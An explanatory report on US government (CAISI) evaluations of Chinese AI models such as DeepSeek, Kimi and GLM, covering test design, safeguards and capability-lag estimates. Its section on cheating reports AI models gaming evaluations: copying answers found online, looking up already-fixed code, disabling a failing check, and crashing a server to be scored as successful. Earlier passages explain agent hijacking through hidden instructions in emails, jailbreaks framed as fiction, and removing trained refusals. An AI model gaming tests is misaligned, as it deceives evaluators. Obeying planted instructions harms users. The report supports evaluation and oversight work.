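# US government evaluations of Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek and Kimi

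## Who tests Chinese models for the US government, and what it has published

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office in the US Department of Commerce that tests artificial intelligence (AI) models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since September 2025 it has published assessments of models from Chinese companies, beginning with three from DeepSeek. CAISI usually compares the Chinese model with several American ones on the same tasks. Depending on the assessment, it has measured how capable the Chinese model is, how much it costs to run, how easily an attacker can make it do harmful things, and how closely its answers follow the positions of the Chinese Communist Party.

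CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency best known for measurement and technical standards. It has no power to ban or license a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which like NIST is part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls, and CAISI has been instructed to work with it.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the office in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, to study the risks of AI systems and advise on reducing them. In August 2024, the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025, presenting the change as a turn away from regulation. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the office would focus more on the potential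 of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out CAISI's new remit. CAISI is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It helps write voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The office that measures American models against Chinese ones therefore also has orders to promote American interests, which is worth remembering when reading its comparisons.

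CAISI has two further tasks concerning what the department called "adversary" AI. It is to assess how capable these systems are and how widely people use them, and to look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in them, including backdoors (hidden behaviour that someone built in and can trigger later). The department named no country in its June statement. CAISI coordinates this work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies.

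In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, its programme for AI policy, and there the target was explicit. In NIST's summary, the plan "directs CAISI to conduct research and publish evaluations of frontier models from the PRC". (Frontier models are the most advanced ones available at a given time.) That summary comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement of the first assessment. It also repeats, from the June remit, the four things that CAISI must assess:

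- The capabilities of US and adversary AI systems. CAISI measures these mainly with sets of tasks in programming, science, mathematics and computer attack.
- The adoption of foreign AI systems. Download counts from model-sharing sites have been one of its main measures.
- The state of international AI competition. In 2026 CAISI began to express this as a capability lag, the time between a US model reaching a given ability and a Chinese model matching it.
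- Security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence arising from the use of adversaries' AI. CAISI has tested whether outsiders can take control of software built on a Chinese model, whether the model will help with malicious requests, and whether it repeats CCP talking points.

Evaluating Chinese models is only part of CAISI's work. In 2026, according to NIST, it agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI during federal procurement, and it signed a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined.

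### DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai

All six known assessments concern models from three companies.

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023. Its general-purpose models have names beginning with V. In January 2025 it released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering.

Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up, also founded in 2023, whose models and chatbot are called Kimi. CAISI has assessed two of its models, Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3.

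Z.ai, also in Beijing, makes the GLM models and until recently was called Zhipu AI. It is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so American firms need a licence to export controlled technology to it.

Washington began to pay close attention to Chinese models because of R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it for free. DeepSeek had also reported spending under $6 million on computing for the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on. That figure excluded salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of chips, but it was far below what most people supposed American developers were spending. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, partly to keep Chinese developers behind, and R1 raised doubts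 about how well the restrictions were working. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On 27 January, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company at the time, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

The worry has since widened from whether China is catching up to whether American businesses are coming to depend on Chinese models. *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, an Associated Press report by Chan and O'Brien (2026), described Chinese models as gaining popularity in the United States because they are affordable and efficient. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the CCP, compared this to the spread of cheap network equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei. Congress later had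 to fund a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by Huawei and another Chinese firm, ZTE. The committees argued that models would be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from.

### Open weights, benchmarks, agents and safeguards

That argument rests on how Chinese developers distribute their models. A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model themselves, which is called self-hosting. A closed-weight model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or an online connection. Developers outside China also release open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss,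 one of the reference models in the first assessment. Publishing the weights does not make a model fully open, since developers often withhold the training data.

Open weights let CAISI download a model and test it on computers it controls, without asking the developer. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the company's main model of spring 2026, this way on rented cloud hardware. Open weights also make a release hard to undo, because the developer cannot recall copies that other people have made.

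A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In SWE-Bench Verified, for example, a model has to repair real faults in software projects, and in GPQA it has to answer difficult science questions. The questions and answers in public benchmarks circulate online and can end up in a model's training data, so a good score may partly reflect memory. CAISI therefore also uses held-out benchmarks, which it or others keep private. CAISI built one of these, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language.

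An agent is a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. Software called a scaffold connects the model to tools such as an email account, a folder of files or a command line. The model chooses an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. For example, an agent asked to sort an inbox is allowed to open messages from strangers, and one of those messages may contain hidden instructions, such as to forward passwords to an outside address. If the agent follows them, the sender has hijacked it.

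Safeguards keep a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train the model to refuse such requests (model-level safeguards), and the provider can add separate filters that check its inputs and outputs (system-level safeguards). A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a refusal, for example by presenting a request for malicious software as a scene in a novel. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak, but is the victim in agent hijacking.

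Safeguards offer much less protection once a model's weights are public. A person who self-hosts the model can leave out the provider's filters and train the model further until it stops refusing. In its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) cautioned that users who self-host an open-weight model can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

### The six known assessments

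| Model | Released | Assessment published | What the testers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January, May and August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | General capability, cost, agent hijacking, jailbreaks, CCP narratives, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics; censorship in four languages; downloads |
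| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics; cost |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 (completed 8 July) | General and cyber capability; safeguards on cyber and biology requests; agent hijacking, jailbreaks |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July 2026; weights due by 27 July | 23 July 2026 | Cyber capability and cyber safeguards, jointly with UK AISI |
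| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August 2026; weights about two weeks later | 17 September 2026 | Cyber capability |

The DeepSeek assessment was the broadest of the 2025 assessments. CAISI used 19 benchmarks to compare the three Chinese models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST, some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and other federal agencies.

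The assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking was shorter. CAISI reused most of the earlier method but left out cost, hijacking and jailbreaks. It expanded the set of questions for measuring censorship and asked them in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. It also put those questions to a model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which is not in the table.

CAISI changed its evaluations in 2026. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it introduced a way to combine many benchmarks into one estimate of ability, and it published nothing on hijacking, jailbreaks or censorship. It covered hijacking and jailbreaks again in its full 21-page report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The key findings it posted on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 omit political censorship and download counts, both prominent in 2025. Of the four subjects in its remit, CAISI has covered capability most consistently, and its latest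 two assessments deal only with cyberattack.

The first of those two was a joint project with the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also tests open-weight models on its own and had already examined GLM-5.2. The results, published in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), are preliminary. The two institutes released them a week after Moonshot had opened Kimi K3 to users and before the deadline for releasing its weights, and they ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

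Z.ai also launched GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights, which it held back for two weeks to complete safety evaluations and security work, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence. That licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions. CAISI's assessment followed on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

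No later CAISI assessment of a Chinese model is known as of 5 December 2026, although newer models have come out. The South Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro by 26 October.

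## Setting up a fair test of a foreign model

The tester's choice of settings, the software around the model and the limit on how much text it may produce can each change a model's score by several points. CAISI described its choices most fully in the appendix to its GLM-5.2 report, and more briefly for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.

### Self-hosting or using the developer's service

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's API, the online connection that lets other software use the model. It sent nothing to Z.ai, DeepSeek or other companies that host their models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI had also used local copies of the weights for its first DeepSeek assessment. CAISI queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's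 closed-weight models through cloud services.

Self-hosting keeps private test questions from the Chinese developer, so the developer cannot train its next model on them. It also prevents Z.ai from changing the model halfway through the test or giving testers a better-behaved version than other users get. Self-hosting also helps testers find the cause of a behaviour. Ticong inferred that DeepSeek's political censorship was part of the model, since it appeared even when no outside service could have filtered the answers.

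The drawback is that many people never use the bare model. Someone who types a question into the DeepSeek app also gets any filters the company has added, and the conversation goes to the company's servers. Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the 2025 assessment a "political hit piece" and said there was no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft. But CAISI ran its tests on its own servers, so they could not have produced evidence either way about how DeepSeek stores or shares app users' data. Ordinary benchmarks would also be unlikely to expose a backdoor that responds only to a rare trigger. The office, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is still responsible for looking for backdoors.

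The hosted version of a model can also have more safeguards than the downloadable one. Z.ai said it had added systems to GLM-5.3 to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). eWeek reported that Z.ai was giving only vetted security partners access to sensitive features for building exploits (working attacks on software flaws). Only the training comes with the downloadable weights. CAISI warned that tests through the companies' APIs might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

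UK AISI and CAISI did not have this freedom with Kimi K3, because Moonshot had not yet released its weights. They could run only some of their cyber tests, so they estimated the model's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and gave the estimate a wider margin of error than those for other models. But they got results out early, which is useful because nobody can recall the model after its release.

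### Settings, prompts and the developer's own scores

Once the weights are on its servers, CAISI has to configure the model. For both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used the developer's recommended settings and the maximum amount of reasoning. Two of the settings, temperature and top_p, control how random the choice of each next word is. Others limit how much text the model can take in and produce.

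Developers can be specific about these settings. Z.ai's download page for *GLM-5.3* lists a top_p of 0.95 for one benchmark and 1.0 for another. The model has three levels of reasoning effort, and Z.ai tells anyone trying to reproduce its scores to use the highest. A tester who used the lowest would not be measuring the performance Z.ai advertised.

CAISI also had to choose between two versions of GLM-5.2. The FP8 version stores each weight in 8 bits instead of the original 16, which halves the memory needed but can reduce accuracy. CAISI used FP8 because Z.ai seemed to run that version for its customers.

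To check for mistakes, CAISI tried to reproduce scores the developers had published. It succeeded on the science test GPQA-Diamond for both models, and on the mathematics test AIME 2026 for GLM-5.2. This is good evidence that CAISI had not accidentally impaired the models and that FP8 had done little harm. But both tests consist of questions with short answers, so the check is weaker for long tasks in which the model works as an agent.

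The wording of the instructions also affected the results. CAISI ran the mathematics benchmarks with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without this prompt. When CAISI used it, GLM-5.2 came within about two points of the best American model on all three benchmarks. A tester who had not looked up the prompt could have reported a clear American lead that was mostly due to formatting.

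### The same scaffold and the same budget

An agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold. CAISI runs most of its agent tests with a standard scaffold called ReAct, in which the model reasons about what to do, takes an action, reads the result and continues. ReAct comes with Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations.

CAISI also limits how much work each agent may do, using a measure called weighted tokens. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Tokens that the model writes count in full. Each distinct input token counts for 23%, and the total input, including everything the model reads more than once, counts for another 2%:

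weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent repairing a software fault writes 200,000 tokens and reads 300,000 tokens of code and error messages. The scaffold sends the conversation back to the model at every step, so the total input might reach 10 million tokens after about 40 steps. The weighted total is 200,000 for the writing, 69,000 for the code and error messages, and 200,000 for the total input. These add up to 469,000, just under CAISI's limit of 500,000 for each SWE-Bench Verified task. The limit is 1 million for PortBench and for CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles.

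If rereading counted in full, an agent that worked in many small steps would use up its budget almost at once. The weights are also fairly close to how some American companies charge. At the prices CAISI listed, OpenAI charged 17% as much for new input to GPT-5.4 mini as for output, and about 2% as much for input stored from earlier steps. DeepSeek's figures for V4 Pro were 50% and 0.4%, so two models with the same weighted budget can cost different amounts to run. Because output counts in full, a model that reasons at length before each action uses up its budget sooner.

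Other evaluators put more effort into helping each model do its best. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, adapts the scaffold to give an agent "the best shot at succeeding", a process it calls elicitation (*DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, 2025). UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone does not show how many more tasks a model could solve with further engineering.

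Using the same scaffold for every model is better for ranking them, because no model gets more help than another, but worse for estimating a threat, since a capable attacker would adapt the scaffold to the model. CAISI's scores therefore probably understate what a skilled team could get out of either country's models. Extra engineering might narrow or widen the gap between them, and tests with a single scaffold can't show which. CAISI acknowledged that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' and said that its prompts, scaffold and token budgets were the likely reasons.

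The rules also vary between CAISI's own tests. On ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, CAISI adjusted the scaffold to match the benchmark's public version and allowed 300 messages per task. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3 later that month, and the institutes gave no reason for the difference. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and UK AISI found the same on its own narrow cyber tasks, which provides some reassurance.

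### Safeguards on or off

CAISI has to decide whether to test American models with their providers' filters switched on. In the GLM-5.2 assessment it used two configurations:

| Type of test | American closed-weight models | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General and cyber capability | Trained refusals on, provider's filters off | Trained refusals on, no filters added |
| Hijacking, jailbreaks and harmful requests | Trained refusals on, provider's filters on | Trained refusals on, no filters added |

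Turning the filters off makes sense when measuring capability, because a blocked hacking task would count as a failure and make the American model look less able than it is. UK AISI and CAISI also turned them off when they compared American models with Kimi K3. But the public cannot normally use the American models without filters. The results therefore compare what developers in the two countries have built, and they overstate the American advantage in what an ordinary hacker can use. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) noted that the hacking abilities of Chinese open-weight models could reach the public more quickly than those of American models.

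The security tests are harder to defend as a like-for-like comparison. CAISI added no filters to the Chinese models, reasoning that people who self-host them would get them without filters, while customers of Anthropic or OpenAI get the filters. This is the right comparison for a company choosing between a downloaded GLM-5.2 and a commercial American service. It is also right for judging misuse, because an attacker who downloads a model will not add a filter.

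However, the comparison is between a complete American product and one component of a Chinese one. Z.ai's own service may include filters that CAISI never tested, and companies can add their own filters to a downloaded model. If the American service blocks more requests, the cause may be better training or just the filter. The results are therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers train less secure models.

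CAISI could have separated these causes by also running the security tests on the unfiltered versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that it used in the capability tests. This would have shown how much of the difference came from the filters. An American open-weight model, such as the gpt-oss that CAISI used in 2025, can also help separate the effect of a model's country of origin from the effect of publishing its weights.

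The set-up favored the Chinese models in one respect, because CAISI did not test versions from which users had removed the trained refusals, a procedure known as abliteration. CAISI described its results on harmful requests as a lower bound because they measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts.

### Cheating by the models

An agent can sometimes pass a test without having the skill being tested. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, searched the office's past evaluation records for such cases and found two kinds. In "solution contamination", the agent gets an answer it should not have. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

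Most of the contamination came from internet access. On Cybench, a set of puzzles in which the model must break into a system to find a secret string, CAISI found that GPT-5 searched the web for walkthroughs and copied the string from one. On SWE-Bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 looked up newer versions of the software it was supposed to repair, which already contained the fix. OpenAI's o4-mini cheated the grader on the same benchmark, in one case by disabling a built-in check that was failing because of a bug instead of fixing the bug. On CVE-Bench, models had to attack a server through a particular known flaw. GPT-4o instead sent random data to one server until the server stopped responding, and the scoring system counted this as a success.

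CAISI had used Cybench, SWE-Bench Verified and CVE-Bench to assess DeepSeek two months before it reported that models had cheated on them. It identified no successful cheating by DeepSeek's models on Cybench or SWE-Bench Verified, and all the models it named for CVE-Bench were American, so any uncorrected cheating would have tended to exaggerate the American lead. The effect was probably small. CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of the Cybench records and in 0.1% (contamination) and 0.2% (grader gaming) of those for SWE-Bench Verified, while NIST put the American lead over DeepSeek at more than 20% of tasks in software engineering and cyber. CVE-Bench is more of a concern, because the rate was 4.8% and several models had found the same loopholes.

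The true cheating rates may be higher. CAISI had too many records for people to read, so it gave each one to three AI reviewers, along with a list of known tricks and, where possible, the intended solution. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases that averaged at least 5. People then checked the successful cases, which removed false alarms but did not recover cases the reviewers had missed. The records also covered different models and numbers of attempts on each benchmark, so they are a poor basis for ranking models by honesty. UK AISI later used a similar AI monitor and also treated its figures as lower bounds.

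CAISI changed its procedures as a result. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, coding tests now run offline. In cyber tests, agents may install software packages and visit a short list of approved sites. CAISI also rewrote unclear rules. Its old CVE-Bench instructions banned looking up further information, although human researchers would normally study the target's source code. The new ones allow this but forbid searching for a ready-made attack, and they state that crashing the server by other means counts as failure.

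CAISI recommended that benchmark designers specify what agents may do and that evaluators use AI judges to enforce those rules. It had allowed internet access on SWE-Bench Verified and learned only by reading other evaluators' records that they had not. It also urged evaluators to publish their records or at least explain how they check for cheating. Its own GLM-5.2 report doesn't explain this or give a cheating rate, although CAISI scores PortBench with hidden tests, which make it harder for a model to pass with code written only to satisfy the tests.

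### Choosing the benchmarks in advance

An evaluator who runs many benchmarks and reports only some of them can make almost any model look strong or weak. CAISI said it had committed to its set of benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro. It contrasted this with DeepSeek's technical report, whose benchmarks put V4 Pro roughly level with leading American models. CAISI's set included two benchmarks it considered uncontaminated, PortBench and the semi-private part of the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. The semi-private tasks are not public, though a few outside parties may have seen them.

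Committing to tests in advance prevents an evaluator from choosing them after seeing the scores, but the choice can still favour some models, because an evaluator can often guess which kinds of task will suit which models. CAISI did not say when it had made its commitment or where outsiders could check it. The chart CAISI set beside DeepSeek's figures showed only benchmarks on which V4 Pro trailed the American models. The full table also includes mathematics and science tests on which V4 Pro came much closer to the American models or beat some of them.

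CAISI has also changed its set of benchmarks between assessments. Between May and July 2026, it dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done especially badly, and added ExploitBench. Evaluators have to replace tests that become too easy for newer models, but each replacement gives them another chance to influence the comparison. If they published a dated list of benchmarks before each model's release, outsiders could check that they had not chosen tests to favor a particular result.

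## Measuring general capability and how far behind China is

In 2025 CAISI compared the models one benchmark at a time. Since 2026 it has reported China's lag in months, which is easier to grasp than a table of percentages but depends on more assumptions.

### The 2025 scores

Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks in the DeepSeek assessment measured performance. CAISI's later report on Kimi K2 Thinking includes a table of eight benchmarks that covers both Chinese developers. The figures below are percentages of tasks solved and exclude DeepSeek's R1-0528, which scored between R1 and V3.1 on the first three tests.

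| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
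| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

The American lead was largest on agentic tasks in software engineering and cyber. The models scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA and the two mathematics tests, V3.1 beat Opus 4 and trailed only GPT-5 among the American models shown. It also beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on every benchmark except the two for cyber.

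NIST announced that in software engineering and cyber the best American model "solves over 20% more tasks" than DeepSeek V3.1, which could mean a lead of over 20 percentage points or over 1.2 times as many tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 led V3.1 by 11.9 points, or 22% more tasks. In cyber, GPT-5 led by 33.5 points on Cybench (84% more tasks), and Opus 4 led by 30 points on CVE-Bench (82% more). The claim is therefore correct as a ratio on all three benchmarks, though it greatly understates the lead in cyber, but it is wrong for SWE-Bench Verified if it means percentage points. CAISI's DeepSeek report also covered a second software benchmark, Breakpoint, which is not in the Kimi table, so the average lead in software engineering may have been higher.

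The size of the lead also depends on picking the best American model separately for each test. GPT-5 solved only 15% more tasks than V3.1 on SWE-Bench Verified, and Opus 4 was only 6.9 points ahead on Cybench. A buyer choosing one American model would not have got the full advantage in both software engineering and cybersecurity.

Some of the differences are too small to mean much. SMT 2025 has 58 problems, so Kimi's 1.3-point lead over GPT-5 amounts to less than one problem. GPT-5's lead over V3.1 on Cybench is much larger, at about 13 of 40 tasks. CAISI later found three cases in which GPT-5 had obtained a Cybench answer online. Even if GPT-5 would have failed all three without those answers, correcting its score would lower it by 7.5 points and leave it 26 points ahead.

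CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. That description fits the results on Cybench, where the two models tied, and SWE-Bench Verified, where Kimi scored 1.4 points higher. It fits less well on CVE-Bench, where Kimi led by almost 14 points, and on the mathematics tests, where it led by about 7. CAISI also saw the release as a sign that more Chinese companies were joining the leading AI developers. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counted at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable systems by June 2026.

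### From scores to months

To turn a score of 54.8% into a time lag, CAISI needs to know when American models reached the same ability, but older American models often took different tests. CAISI therefore adapted item response theory (IRT), a method from psychology for comparing people by their answers to exam questions, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. In a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argued more broadly for using explicit statistical models in AI testing, partly because they can estimate how difficult each item is.

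CAISI uses one of the simplest versions of IRT. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability p that the model solves the task is:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The formula is easier to work with in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

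When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds of success is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The task's difficulty cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the models' abilities. The method therefore assumes that a stronger model's odds are better by the same factor on every task.

CAISI can't observe θ or δ directly, so it finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a grid of results. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the grid covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two. If such models solve most of an old benchmark but only a third of a new one, the new one must be harder. CAISI can then compare a recent model tested only on the new benchmark with an older model tested only on the old one.

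CAISI reports ability in points similar to the Elo ratings used in chess. A model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of success, and one with a 200-point lead has about three times the odds.

CAISI then plots each model's ability against its release date and draws a straight line through each country's frontier models. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines. In CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, a model counted as frontier only if it was more capable than every earlier model from its country. The lines in that report began with OpenAI's o1, when frontier models started to reason before answering. CAISI also estimates the lag more roughly by finding an American model about as capable as the Chinese one and counting the months since the American model's release.

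### What CAISI found about DeepSeek V4 Pro

In May 2026 CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It put V4 Pro at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The trend lines also showed an American lead of roughly eight months.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
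| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
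| Estimated ability, with 95% interval | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5's odds are 14 to 1, which is a success rate of 93%. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61% of the time. On an easy one that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99% of the time, and a user might not notice the difference.

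Apart from a perfect score in mathematics, none of the benchmark scores shows a gap as wide as the factor of 14, because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. If V4 Pro solved a third of a benchmark's tasks 99% of the time, a third 50% of the time and a third 1% of the time, it would average 50%. With odds 14 times as high on every task, GPT-5.5 would average only 69%, because it would have almost no room to improve on the easy tasks and would still fail most of the very hard ones.

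GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in March 2026, is much closer to V4 Pro. It scores 51 points lower, but the 95% intervals overlap (772 to 828 for V4 Pro and 703 to 795 for GPT-5.4 mini). If the two errors are independent, the difference is 51 ± 54 points, which is just compatible with no difference. A true gap of 51 points would mean that V4 Pro solves 57% of the tasks that GPT-5.4 mini solves half the time. CAISI also had no usable ARC-AGI-2 result for GPT-5.4 mini because of technical problems, so the two estimates are based on different sets of tests.

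CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used IRT to estimate its score on the whole set. The 32% cyber score is therefore partly a product of the statistical model, although the estimate of V4 Pro's overall ability also draws on eight other benchmarks.

### DeepSeek's scores and CAISI's scores

On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which came out about two months earlier. CAISI instead scored V4 Pro 199 points below Opus 4.6, meaning Opus 4.6 had about three times the odds of solving a given task.

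Most of the disagreement comes from which benchmarks each side used. In CAISI's table, V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, and trails it by 1 point on GPQA-Diamond and 5 on SWE-Bench Verified. It trails by much more on PortBench (16 points), ARC-AGI-2 (17) and CTF-Archive-Diamond (14), none of which DeepSeek's report featured. A developer could leave out those three, report every other score accurately and conclude that the models were about equal.

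CAISI weighted its five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally, so the effect of each omission can be estimated. The table below applies the same rule to the nine published scores. It only approximates CAISI's calculation, which also included older benchmarks, but this kind of IRT model ranks AI systems tested on the same tasks in order of their weighted scores.

| Benchmarks included | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
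|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 63% | 71% | 83% |
| Without ARC-AGI-2 | 67% | 73% | 84% |
| Without ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench | 71% | 75% | 84% |
| Without those two and CTF-Archive-Diamond | 84% | 85% | 89% |

Removing the two benchmarks that CAISI considered uncontaminated cuts Opus 4.6's lead roughly in half. Also removing the cyber benchmark almost eliminates the lead, a result close to what DeepSeek reported. GPT-5.5 keeps a lead in every case.

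V4 Pro's poor results on the private tests PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are only weak evidence that DeepSeek trained it on public test questions or very similar material. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive, which CAISI describes as a public benchmark. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, shows the same pattern in software engineering, with 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. Anyone who takes that drop as proof that DeepSeek trained on the answers would have to conclude the same about OpenAI. PortBench may instead be better at separating the strongest models from the rest. A fairer test for contamination would compare public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty.

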